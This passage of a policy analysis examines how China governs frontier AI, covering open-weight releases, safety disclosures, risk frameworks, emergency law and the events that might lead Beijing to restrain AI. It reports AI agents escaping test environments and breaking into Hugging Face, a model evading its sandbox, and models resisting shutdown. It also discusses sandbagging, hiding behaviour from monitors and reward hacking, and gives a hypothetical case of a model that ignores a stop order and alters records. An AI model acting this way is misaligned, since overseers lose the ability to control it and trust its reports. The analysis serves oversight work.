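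The other companies don't share a common approach either. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. DeepSeek adopted its stricter release policy on 3 December, six weeks after the news of its registration. It measures risk against the strongest open model, much as the ministries compare models with a global top ten. DeepSeek may have written its policy with the regulators in mind, but the similarity could equally be a coincidence.

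Regulators probably encouraged some of this caution, most plausibly at Z.ai, but they do not appear to have dictated it, because a coordinated order would have made the companies behave more alike. For now the companies make most of the safety decisions, so a competitor can undermine one company's caution by publishing a more dangerous model first.

### Will Beijing close the best models?

The best reason to think Beijing would restrict open-weight models is the risk of cyberattacks. Lawfare predicts that people will use very capable open models for many kinds of hacking, that some of it will embarrass the Party, and that regulators will then restrict releases. The attacks would not have to threaten Party rule to prompt restrictions. Webster compares the possible damage to China's reputation with the blame it received over Covid-19.

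The American model Mythos existed by June 2026 at the latest, so if Chinese models trail by three to eight months, one of them should match it by about February 2027. Matching its cyber skills may take longer, since Chinese models were further behind in that area in July. Beijing would then have to decide whether to let anyone download a Chinese model as dangerous as the American one its officials have been complaining about. Criminals could use it against Chinese hospitals and banks as easily as against foreign ones. Officials would have a licensing system ready, and Alibaba has shown that a Chinese company can keep its best model closed and still do business.

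However, officials can wait if they expect new dangers to appear abroad first. Several Chinese experts told Webster that this would probably happen in America, giving Beijing time to block a release. Officials may also believe that milder measures are enough, such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data. And Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will compel them to restrict open-weight models. The largest models need expensive hardware, and anyone who used one to organise a protest would still have to reach people through networks that the state watches closely.

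The main argument against closing China's models is that China would lose too much. Its companies would have to sell API access to foreigners who don't trust them, and the companies lack the computing power to do it. Chinese chipmakers would lose models to work with, and Beijing would have less to offer the countries it wants in its new AI organization. Trivium China Podcast notes that people in China have hoped for 15 years that the country could build an alternative to American technology and win a following for it abroad. Open models are the closest it has come. A Lawfare article argues that countries whose models become the base for other people's work gain an advantage that grows over time, so even a year's pause could set a country back significantly. Closing the models would not protect China from the United States either, since American agencies already have better ones.

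These losses would be much smaller if Beijing held back one or two models a year and let companies publish the rest. Foreign users who mostly want a cheap, good model would barely miss one that was unusually good at hacking. Chinese companies could still sell access to it through their own servers, where they could watch for misuse. Partial closure is more likely than a general ban, and it would require little more than making some of the automatic licences conditional.

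The main difficulty would be identifying which model to restrict before its weights are published. A company that wants to publish has little reason to tell officials about an alarming test result, and officials who expect American developers to encounter every danger first could miss one that appears in a Chinese model. If they learned of it only after the weights were published, their new licensing powers would apply only to later models.

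## What Chinese developers and regulators already do about frontier risks

If a Chinese model had a dangerous capability, the developer's engineers would probably notice first. Outside testers might learn of it next, if the company gave them access, and independent researchers could find it once the model was public. All three groups in China are doing more about frontier risks than they were a year ago, but no known rule requires any of them to warn the government if they find such a capability.

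### What the companies publish

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies (the seven leading developers plus Baidu and StepFun) released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a published safety test result that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of those results were available by launch day. For 813 models, it found no safety disclosure at all.

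These figures are bad, but they should be read with care. SemiAnalysis counted releases as far back as 2021, before ChatGPT, and gave a minor variant of Qwen the same weight as a flagship model. Companies may also have run tests without publishing them. Any company that files a public chatbot with the CAC has to test it first, though mostly for forbidden content. The 3.6 percent therefore measures what outsiders can learn about Chinese models, and the companies and the government may know much more.

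A co-author of *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* wrote in a personal post that Chinese companies, unlike the leading American ones, neither tested new frontier models for dangerous capabilities before deployment nor followed published safety policies. The co-author considered the American companies' steps insufficient too.

Some AI companies outside China also have poor safety practices. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, reviewers gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral, which came last. Anthropic got the highest grade.

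### Tencent's system card and DeepSeek's outside test

In late 2026 some Chinese companies began to disclose more. Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model. A system card describes a model's abilities, the tests it has been through and its safeguards. Tencent's includes evaluations of frontier risks by independent third parties, which Thorbecke calls a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned a third party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control.

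Thorbecke doesn't name the assessors or report what they found. It would help to know whether they had a version of the model without its usual refusals, and whether they could publish a bad result over the company's objections. An assessor who depends on developers for work has some reason to be lenient. V4 Pro was already public when Thorbecke reported the assessment in December, so the test may have come too late to influence its release. Still, both companies let outsiders test for a kind of danger that Chinese developers had mostly ignored in public, and their competitors will find it harder to say that such tests are impractical.

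More worryingly, Tencent has also disclosed that the model took part in its own development. According to its announcement of an early version, Hy4 preview, the model proposed ways to improve training methods, data and evaluations, ran experiments, and used the results in later rounds. Tencent calls this "an early-stage recursive self-improvement loop". The model also increased the capacity of the system that serves its answers to users by 31.8 percent.

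TC260 had warned about this kind of development in September. A system card would give regulators little control over it, because a company publishes the card once the model is finished, and the self-improvement loop runs earlier, inside the laboratory. China's rules on generative AI exempt such internal research. If Hy4's successor learned to improve itself much faster than Tencent expected, the company could keep using it internally for months before anyone outside had a right to ask about it.

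Other companies have taken smaller steps. Concordia AI reported in October that ByteDance had a new safety department, and described DeepSeek's efforts to reduce reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. Tang Jie of Z.ai has written that for a technology able to alter the course of civilisation, safety becomes the "fundamental precondition for the technology's continued existence" (translated by the newsletter Inferential Gap). According to the newsletter, American AI leaders have clearly influenced Tang's thinking.

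After the Shanghai conference in July, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* concluded that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. Several people told the Asia Society that American chip restrictions made this worse by leaving less computing power for tests. This complaint is convenient for companies that would rather use their chips for training, but it is probably partly true.

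Companies that do what the rules require and little more would probably test for dangerous capabilities fairly quickly if a regulator told them to. They already maintain banks of thousands of political test questions because the CAC requires it. Their testing therefore depends heavily on what the state requires.

### The Shanghai laboratory's yellow and red lines

The most developed Chinese proposal for what to ask comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, which wrote a risk framework with Concordia AI in 2025. The laboratory then used it to test recent frontier models. The tests covered seven areas:

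- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that a model carries out without adequate human control
- deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

In each area, the framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk. To judge where a model falls relative to these lines, testers consider where people will use it, who or what might cause harm, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. The same ability can therefore be more dangerous in one setting than another. For example, a model that can copy itself is less of a threat on an isolated computer than on a server with internet access and a budget.

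| Zone | Position of the model | What the framework calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring |
| Yellow | Between the two lines | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspension of development, deployment or both |

The last row goes further than any of China's official texts on AI because it calls on developers to suspend development itself past a certain point, which would be capability restraint in the full sense.

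In the 2025 tests, no model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, but none had reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. The latter two results now look outdated, because Moonshot's models have since become much better at cyber tests and Tencent's model has run experiments on its own training. Repeating the 2025 tests would probably find more results in the yellow zone, though it is hard to guess how close today's models are to a red line.

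The framework is voluntary, and the laboratory cannot make Alibaba or DeepSeek hand over a model before release. The framework also relies on models behaving normally during tests. A model that detected the evaluation and deliberately did worse could be placed in the green zone when it belongs in the red zone.

Thorbecke mentions a separate study in which a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models. It found that the "basic building blocks" of losing human control were already present and measurable. This weakens one excuse regulators might use, that loss of control is too speculative to test for.

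### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which repeatedly tests models from several countries to compare them over time. The tests cover cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, Concordia combines measures of a model's capability and safety into a risk index, so a very capable model with good safeguards can score better than a weaker one that complies with harmful requests.

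*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which describes an earlier edition, reported that the highest risk index reached by any model rose over a year by 17 percent for chemical risks, 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks and 50 percent for loss of control. These figures track only the riskiest model so far, so they can rise even when most models are getting safer. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early in some areas and then fell, which suggests that Chinese developers can reduce these risks when they try.

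Concordia reported in May 2026 that, in the first quarter, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. It launched version 2.0 of the platform at the Shanghai conference on 19 July, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of that rise may come from the change of method if the new version uses harder tests or a different scale. But the rise would also fit events that summer, when American and Chinese models broke out of their test environments.

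The May result is more useful for judging how China might respond. It showed improvement on misuse, the danger that companies understand best and that regulators punish, but not on loss of control, which has few victims so far and no rule that sets a pass mark.

Research on these problems is growing. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Most of the research groups are at universities, and it is unclear how much money reaches independent researchers. Even so, the number of people in China who could recognise a dangerous model is probably rising quickly, although they mostly get to see a model only after it has been released for download.

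### Who tests for the state

The China AI Safety and Development Association launched on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and by mid-2025 it still had no testing role in China. Its address and phone number are at Tsinghua University. Singer and colleagues found its relationship to the government unclear, although its leaders credibly claim official support. Its loose structure is not unusual, since Canada, France and India have also built institutes out of existing organisations.

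Its people may matter more than its structure. They include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; the computer scientist Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. They could explain to senior leaders why loss of control is a serious risk, and officials have repeatedly raised that idea in speeches, which suggests that someone has. A specific warning, for example that a Hangzhou company's new model lied to its testers last week, would need a different channel, because Xue and Yao would have to hear about it before they could pass it on.

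Some of its members test models for risks ranging from harming China's image to advising someone on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, is the member closest to a regulator. In July 2025 it graded 15 models: nine Qwen models, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT rated one a "controllable" risk, three low and nine medium. The other two presumably did worse. CAICT has found serious risks in some of its tests but mostly does not name the models.

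Anonymous results are nearly useless to a hospital choosing a chatbot, but the anonymity matters less for restraint, because CAICT knows which models did badly and can tell the ministry. The bigger weakness is what CAICT chooses to measure. Its safety benchmark once covered topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, the invention of false facts, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. All fifteen models in that test hallucinated more than 10 percent of the time, which is a real fault in a product but not a reason to halt a training run.

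CAICT launched a new round of evaluations in 2026, and the authorities have started work on a state-led safety benchmark for large models. The benchmark addresses concerns including data leaks and hallucinations (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The Asia Society likewise found in July that regulators were still concentrating on information security and content.

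Much of the most detailed public evidence about dangerous Chinese models comes from foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3 got around its sandbox, and CAISI, the American testing body, examined the capabilities, security and safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Officials in Beijing can read these reports, but they have reason to distrust a rival government's assessment of a Chinese company. The foreign testers also work mainly on models that are already public.

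### The agent guidelines and the planned law

The state has gone furthest with AI agents, in its May 2026 guidelines. Under the guidelines, if a company's AI purchasing agent started sending money to an unknown supplier, the agent's developer should be able to notice, stop the payments and undo the damage. A person should also have had the final say over the purchase.

Besides loss of control, The Straits Times lists data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities among the risks in the guidelines. Data poisoning and manipulation usually involve an attacker, and the remedies resemble ordinary cybersecurity. These remedies should reduce everyday accidents but would do less against a capable system that hid its behaviour. They also don't require developers to keep an agent off the market if it fails to meet them.

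China's standards include a role for outside bodies and security researchers in auditing open models, and they allow developers to hire outside assessors. Tencent and DeepSeek have used this existing option, but other companies don't have to. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated.

A national AI law could change that. In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, said the government would speed up its research on AI legislation that year. In August a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting much the same. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC announced that China would accelerate work on a "foundational, comprehensive" AI law, Caixin reported. Wang also promised legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI.

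Wang gave no date. Some foreign coverage described the plan as legislation for AI's full life cycle, but Wang used that phrase for safety standards and ethical norms, which can be much weaker than a law. The promised rules on computing power could be important, because a government that wanted to limit training would start there. However, Wang spoke of legislation to "safeguard" such shared resources, which sounds more like helping companies get chips than limiting how many they can use. It may also matter that the announcement came from the NDRC, the agency in charge of AI Plus.

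China's legislature normally reads a bill up to three times and asks for public comments between readings. Since the government had not published a draft by early December, passing a law before late 2027 would be fast.

### What is missing, and how soon it could come

China still has no binding threshold, a level of capability or danger at which a developer must act. The Shanghai laboratory's red lines would work as thresholds, but developers don't have to follow them. The ministries' October export proposal sets a threshold of 10^26 training calculations, but only for deciding which models need an export licence. Officials could use the same number in a safety rule without much technical work.

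Developers also do not have to tell the government before they start a large training run. This gap would be the easiest to close, because a short notice giving the run's size, location and planned safety tests would take a laboratory very little effort. Officials would then know where to look if something went wrong. State investors and grid companies probably already have some of this information, but they have no reason to combine it.

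The hardest gap to close is that the power to block a model and the expertise to test it belong to different organisations. The CAC can refuse to let a chatbot launch, and the commerce ministry may soon be able to refuse a licence to publish weights, but neither has shown that it can test for dangerous capabilities. The Shanghai laboratory, CAICT and Concordia have more of the expertise but no power to stop developers. For a warning from them to lead to a halt, it would have to reach the CAC or the commerce ministry, whose officials would then have to act on tests they had not ordered and might not understand.

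Some observers are more optimistic. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, describes China's compulsory testing of consumer products as stronger than any American requirement, though roughly equal to what the leading American companies did voluntarily. It also stresses that China's national standards name loss of control as a risk. Thorbecke thinks Chinese companies are getting more serious about safety, partly because of pressure at home. On this view, the gaps are closing fast and the 3.6 percent figure is out of date.

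Within about a year and a half, China has gained a working risk monitor, a system card with outside tests, and guidelines that name loss of control as a risk. Regulators have also quickly turned voluntary guidance into enforceable standards before, as with the labelling of AI content. If the leadership ordered tests for dangerous capabilities, China could probably have a basic testing system running within a year, staffed largely by people who already do this work.

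But nearly all the progress so far is in research and voluntary disclosure, and a company can abandon either when a competitor gets ahead. Developers will keep releasing new models before the law is in place. Moonshot replaced K3 with a much stronger model within about three months, and at that pace it would release at least four more before the end of 2027.

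## What could lead Beijing to restrain frontier AI

Chinese institutions could probably start testing models for dangerous capabilities within a year of an order from the leadership, but something would have to prompt the order. Harm from AI in China or abroad could frighten the leaders, experts could persuade them, or a change in the race with the United States could mean that China would lose less by holding back. The table gives rough estimates of what each trigger would lead to by itself.

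| Trigger | Most likely restraint | Likely duration |
|---|---|---|
| Deadly or costly accident at home | Halt for the company responsible, stricter tests for the others | Months for the halt, permanent for the tests |
| AI-enabled attack on Chinese infrastructure | Closed release of models that are good at hacking | Years |
| AI-driven unrest | Tighter filters, suspended services | Days or weeks for suspensions, permanent for filters |
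| Mass job loss | Limits on using AI in some occupations | Until employment recovers |
| Serious incident abroad | Guidance and tests; a pause in new releases if many people died | Months |
| Expert warnings that reach Xi | Compulsory tests and human approval of risky research | Permanent, but slow to arrive |
| Verified American slowdown | Matching cap on training | As long as Washington complied |
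| China drawing level or ahead | None by itself, but a cap would cost less | As long as the lead felt safe |

Most of these measures would leave laboratories free to train stronger models.

### Harm inside China

An accident caused by a Chinese model would probably bring the quickest response, because it would have victims and a company for officials to punish. After the Wenzhou train crash, the first sackings came within a day. Officials would probably halt the responsible company's work, perhaps including its training runs, and let its competitors carry on under stricter rules, so China would lose little ground to the United States.

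The closest Chinese precedent so far was mild. In early 2026, technology companies and local governments rushed to use OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025, since updated) describes how central regulators swiftly restricted it at state-owned companies and government agencies. Other people could keep running it. The national computer emergency team, CNCERT, warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data.

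A serious accident might also go unrecognised. If a hospital's AI system recommended slightly wrong doses to hundreds of patients, doctors and managers could blame each other for months before anyone suspected the model. An accident is most likely to prompt Beijing to restrain AI when the harm is sudden and investigators can trace it to one company.

Beijing's response to an attack on infrastructure would depend on whose AI model the attackers used. In November Qiushi wrote that criminals had used AI in automated attacks on water and power systems in several cities around the world in 2026. It did not say whether any of the cities were Chinese. If attackers blacked out Chengdu with a closed American model, Beijing would want stronger AI for defense, which its state security minister already wants. If they used a downloaded Chinese model, officials would have an obvious reason to stop developers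 from publishing the weights of similar models. That restriction could last for years, because the attackers would keep their copies. But a cap on training would be unlikely, because the army and the security services would want models with the same hacking abilities.

Officials would readily act against AI-driven unrest. If a fake recording of a Party leader spread, they could delete it, close the accounts sharing it and suspend a chatbot in the affected province within hours. Stopping work on the next frontier model would hardly help, since people can already make convincing fakes. A company whose assistant gave political advice to hundreds of millions of people would threaten the Party's authority in a different way, but the Party would probably take over the company and keep the model.

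Mass job loss would build up more slowly. CCTV told viewers in July 2026 that AI was not a tool for replacing people but a force for upgrading the whole economy. Officials would have trouble defending that line if millions of clerks and drivers lost their jobs to AI. But the leadership went ahead with the 2021 tutoring ban even though it destroyed many jobs, so unemployment alone does not dictate its decisions. The leadership could also protect workers more directly by limiting driverless taxis or making it harder to dismiss staff. A cap on training would help only if the next generation of models was likely to replace many more people than the current one.

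### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. This gave Beijing a serious foreign incident to react to, less than a week after Xi had warned in Shanghai about loss of control.

Chinese media first treated the attack on Hugging Face as good news about Chinese AI, because the company had used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse it. On 23 July, Chen, Tao and Chen (2026), in *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, quoted experts who concluded that openness and cooperation work better than technology barriers. Shen's (2026) headline, *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, gave the model even more credit. Both headlines seem to exaggerate the model's role. According to EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security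 Risks* (2026), Hugging Face's own security team contained the intrusion, and GLM-5.2 helped to investigate it afterwards.

A day later, a commentary on Qiushi's website took the danger more seriously. It said that people's long-standing fear had finally come true, and explained how a system with no malice could do harm by pursuing a narrow goal. It blamed the incident on the American preference for letting markets guide AI. It asked leading companies to develop AI prudently, add guardrails and set limits on what agents may decide, but said that refusing to develop or use AI was certainly not the answer.

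Beijing announced no pause, emergency inspection of Chinese laboratories or new limit on training. Three days after the commentary, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, then China's most talked-about model. In late August, according to EconoTimes, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily discussed how defenders could spot risky behaviour when several agents work together. In September TC260 added such cases to its voluntary safety framework.

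The Hugging Face incident led to commentary and guidance, but no restraint. By contrast, the State Council suspended approvals of new nuclear plants five days after the Fukushima accident in 2011. But the Hugging Face incident was a weak test of whether a foreign incident could lead Beijing to restrain frontier AI, because nobody died, no Chinese organisation is known to have been harmed, and the incident reflected well on a Chinese model.

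A foreign AI incident that killed thousands of people would be much harder to present as an advertisement for Chinese AI. Beijing might then stop approving new frontier models for a few months while it checked them. It could also conclude that American companies were reckless and Chinese ones were not, especially if the accident involved a type of system that China did not use. China's pause in approving nuclear plants after Fukushima was easier to justify because Chinese reactors could plausibly fail in a similar way.

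### Experts who might change the leaders' minds

Expert warnings could lead Beijing to restrain frontier AI even without a disaster, and they now reach readers well outside the research community. In January 2026, People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, published *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, a dialogue with the safety researcher Zeng Yi on why the world was paying attention to superintelligence.

More surprisingly, Fang Binxing has also warned about the dangers of AI. He is best known for helping to design the filtering system that separates China's internet from the rest of the world, so people in Beijing are unlikely to see him as a Western-style campaigner. Guangming Online's *如何给智能体划边界？院士谈人工智能衍生安全风险* (2026) summarises a speech in which he argued that AI doesn't need to be conscious to be dangerous, because an agent that gives its goal more weight than its constraints will treat human intervention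 as an obstacle. He blamed reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for results and can weaken its adherence to limits along the way.

Fang proposed four rules:

- AI may plan, but may not rewrite its ultimate goals.
- AI may improve itself, but may not approve its own evolution.
- AI may use resources, but may not set up a loop in which it keeps acquiring more.
- AI may use tools, but may not widen its own permissions.

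The rule on self-improvement could become a real restraint. Tencent's Hy4 has already proposed and run experiments on its own training. Requiring a person to approve each round could slow such work to the speed at which people can check it, but the rule would do almost nothing if an engineer could approve a thousand changes with one click. Fang did not ask for a halt, and his first clause on each point allows the activity to continue.

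Ideas like these could take a long time to become policy. Chan dates China's turning point on climate change to the late 2000s, after scientists had been warning about it for decades. AI researchers may be able to move faster because they can show officials a misbehaving model today, while climate scientists had to rely mostly on forecasts. Xi also uses AI researchers' vocabulary. But they don't agree on how close the danger is, and an adviser who told Xi to stop the country's best laboratories would need to be very sure.

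### A slower America, or a stronger China

A verified American slowdown would remove China's best reason to keep developing frontier AI, which is that stopping alone would leave it further behind. Thompson describes Americans who say they cannot slow down because China won't. Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States, so each side's refusal gives the other a reason to refuse.

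Beijing's response to a proposed slowdown depends partly on who proposes it. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" and says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). He is predicting China's response to terms set by competitors. A binding limit on American AI that Washington allowed Chinese inspectors to check would be a different offer. No American government has made such an offer, so there is no direct evidence of how Beijing would respond.

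Beijing might respond to an American slowdown by speeding up. If the United States paused for six months without asking for anything in return, China could catch up before deciding whether to join. China would therefore be more likely to show restraint if Washington continued its slowdown only on condition that China accepted a matching cap. The cap would probably collapse soon after either side suspected the other of cheating.

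Some people in China already think the gap with American AI is closing fast. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou, 2026), an essay for a Beijing reading club, reports that K3 came fourth among 189 models on one index, and that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 beat leading American models on a test of finding software flaws. Individual tests can overstate a model's ability, and Chinese models still trail American ones by three to eight months overall. But leaders who read essays like this may expect China to catch up soon.

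Catching up with the United States would push Beijing both toward and away from restraint. China could pause without falling far behind, and it could no longer count on dangers appearing in American laboratories first. But its goal of leading the world in AI would be closer than ever. Beijing would also have more secrets to protect, so it might stop releasing its models' weights while continuing to train stronger ones. A lead would make it easier for China to cap AI development, but its leaders would still need a reason to want a cap.

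The triggers are more likely to lead to restraint in combination. An accident at a Chinese laboratory would probably halt that laboratory's work. A national cap on frontier AI would become realistic if the accident happened while China was level with the United States in AI and Washington was prepared to accept the same limit.

### What China's emergency system covers

In a crisis, officials would turn to an emergency system that China built for events such as floods, earthquakes and epidemics. China added AI to this system in February 2025, in a new National Emergency Response Plan. The plan lists "artificial intelligence security" with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. This is plausible, but the list also includes network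 data security, and most data leaks are not catastrophic, so officials may have had ordinary security failures in mind when they added AI.

Zhang and colleagues explain that China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs of trouble, limiting the harm, and rebuilding. In September 2025, TC260 issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. The guidelines are voluntary and cover services, so they offer little help with a model that misbehaves inside a laboratory before it has any users.

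CAC measures in force since November 2025 require most network operators to report a serious cybersecurity incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one. These duties are binding. California's rule for large AI developers allows 24 hours, even when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the Chinese duty applies only when an incident harms networks, systems or data. If a model lied to its testers and damaged nothing, its developer could reasonably argue that it had nothing to report.

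The Emergency Response Law adds a general ban on delaying, falsifying or concealing reports of emergencies, and on obstructing anyone who reports them, according to China Daily's *New law aims to ensure timely accurate reporting on emergencies*. The ban protects an engineer more once officials recognise an emergency than during the earlier argument about whether one exists.

On 6 November 2026 China's legislature amended the Emergency Response Law and 14 other laws. The amendments did not concern AI and were not preparation for AI emergencies. The only change to the Emergency Response Law replaces county-level departments with provincial-level ones in Article 29, according to the text of the decision published by China Military Online (2026). Similar changes to other laws, such as those on forests and islands, concern which level of government draws up official plans. The changes took effect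 the same day, under a presidential order that Xinhua published.

### A proposal to prevent emergencies, and its weak points

Zhang and colleagues want China to put more effort into prevention. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes, which stop fires from starting, as opposed to fire escapes, which limit the losses. They mainly propose that every frontier developer adopt a frontier safety policy, which names dangerous capabilities, says how the company will test for them, and commits it in advance to specific precautions if a model reaches a given level of capability.

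Under the proposal, the CAC would register a model only if its developer had such a policy and the model had passed tests for catastrophic risks. The regulator could use the tests the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already developed. The policy would set thresholds above the current model's level, so the company would have to decide how to handle its next model before building it. In an emergency, developers would restrict access to the model, including for their own staff, and computing providers would look for copies running without authorization.

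This would fill a real gap, and regulators could attach it to a process that companies already know. But there are several objections:

- **It would start too late for some models.** The exemption for internal research would still apply unless regulators narrowed it.

- **Companies might set easy thresholds.** Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that self-governance can lead to secrecy and underreporting. They also warn that government rules can become too rigid.

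- **Promises can weaken under competition.** Three Chinese companies signed commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, and none had done so when the paper appeared. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues see this as a reason to make the policies compulsory.

- **Tests can miss new dangers.** Developers can only set thresholds for capabilities they have thought of.

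The paper also recommends blameless investigations, in which staff explain what went wrong without fear of punishment. That would require a large change in China, where official accident reports have focused on whom to punish. An engineer who expects to lose a job over a bad test result has a strong incentive to rerun the test until the result improves.

### From an engineer's alarm to the Politburo

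In one hypothetical case, a developer in Shenzhen uses an unreleased model to run experiments on its own training. The company and dates are invented, but each delay has a precedent or an obvious motive.

1. **Day 1: the engineer.** An engineer finds that the model kept a job running after staff told it to stop, then altered the records. It might be a software fault. The team leader wants to see it happen again before telling anyone, because the launch is three weeks away.

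2. **Day 5: the managers.** They can stop the run at once, but this would delay the launch. They could instead fix the immediate problem and say nothing, since the model damaged no network. If it had broken into another company's system, the four-hour deadline would apply, but the managers could still report a hacking incident without mentioning that their own model was the hacker.

3. **Day 12: the province.** An employee threatens to go public, so the managers inform the provincial CAC office. It can demand explanations and suspend the company's public services. City leaders who helped to pay for the data centre ask it to wait for firmer evidence.

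4. **Day 20: the ministries.** The central CAC asks the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the think tank CAICT to examine the model, which behaves perfectly during the tests. MIIT calls the case a technical fault. The Ministry of State Security classifies the file, so outside experts who might recognise the pattern never see it.

5. **Day 40: the leadership.** A summary reaches Xi and the rest of the Politburo Standing Committee. The engineer's warning that a model had resisted shutdown and hidden the evidence may by now read as a note that a company has corrected a fault in its software.

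Forty days is slow for AI. Moonshot published K3's weights eleven days after launching the model, so the Shenzhen company could have launched on schedule and published its weights before Xi read the summary. Outside AI, forty days is not especially slow. After the gene-editing death in 2025, more than six months passed without any public sanction.

A warning could also reach senior officials much faster. An employee might post the evidence online, the American government might use the new incident channel, or state investors might contact the officials directly. In the Ant case, Xi received a report on the reaction to Jack Ma's speech and stopped the share sale within ten days. But a developer can keep its test results private, whereas Ma's speech was public.

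Once officials understood the danger, they would have different powers:

| Who | What they could order | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Stop training, cut off staff access, cancel the launch | Loses time to competitors |
| Provincial CAC office | Suspend a public service, demand information | Unclear authority over internal research |
| Central CAC | Refuse or suspend a public service nationwide | Same exemption for internal research |
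| Commerce ministry | Refuse permission to publish weights, if the October proposal takes effect | No power over use inside China |
| MIIT | Tell telecoms companies to cut connections | Cannot delete copies abroad |
| Politburo Standing Committee | Halt one laboratory or all of them | Depends on what others report |

The CAC or MIIT could probably interpret its powers broadly in an emergency, and few companies would object. But an official who halted a national champion over what turned out to be a software fault would be held responsible for the mistake, while one who waited for instructions could blame superiors.

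### Whether there would be a warning

The triggers that depend on harm all assume an accident bad enough to frighten the leadership, clear enough for investigators to explain, and small enough for the country to survive. Loss of control might not happen that way. A model could behave well until it had copied itself widely or gained control of important systems, and an order to stop it would then come too late.

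A researcher at an MIIT centre has made part of this argument in a national newspaper. In *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能*, Fan (2026) rejects the idea of building general AI first and then relying on guardrails and adversarial testing to manage the risks. A model may disguise its behaviour when it has information about its training or monitoring, and a habit of exploiting loopholes in its rewards may develop into exploiting its supervision. Fan writes that defenders have to cover every route because an attacker needs only one that they missed. He wants safety to be part of a model's structure, like the load-bearing walls of a building.

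This objection is strong, but it probably goes too far if it means there will be no warnings at all. Less capable models tend to be clumsy, and several have already disobeyed shutdown orders or escaped from tests without doing lasting damage. Beijing responded to these visible, limited warnings with guidance. If the leadership waits for a worse warning, it may get one, or it may get used to small incidents and stop paying attention.

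The warnings could also become rarer as the danger grows. If models get better at recognising when they are being tested, tests will produce fewer alarming results whether or not the models are safer. A regulator who counts incidents would then relax while the danger was increasing, and pulling the plug, as The Straits Times suggested, would probably come too late.

Relying on an accident to persuade Beijing to restrain frontier AI is risky. Expert persuasion and a reciprocal slowdown could lead to limits before anyone is hurt. China's response to Fukushima shows that Beijing can stop approving a technology before it causes harm in China. But engineers could explain exactly how a reactor might fail, while AI researchers would have to convince the leadership without being able to say which model will fail, or when.

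### Signs to watch

Some developments would show that restraint was becoming more likely:

- **Tests for internal models.** Regulators require outside tests for dangerous capabilities before a company uses a powerful model for its own research. Tests that apply only to public chatbots would mean much less.

- **Notice of large training runs.** Developers have to tell the government before they start. Officials who wanted to cap training would need this information first.

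- **A refused licence.** The commerce ministry stops a company from publishing a model's weights and gives a safety reason. Continued automatic approval would point the other way.

- **A named Chinese model.** Officials or Party media discuss a loss-of-control incident involving a Chinese developer as openly as they discussed OpenAI's.

- **An emergency plan for AI.** The State Council names a lead agency for AI emergencies, says who can order a shutdown, and holds exercises with the laboratories.

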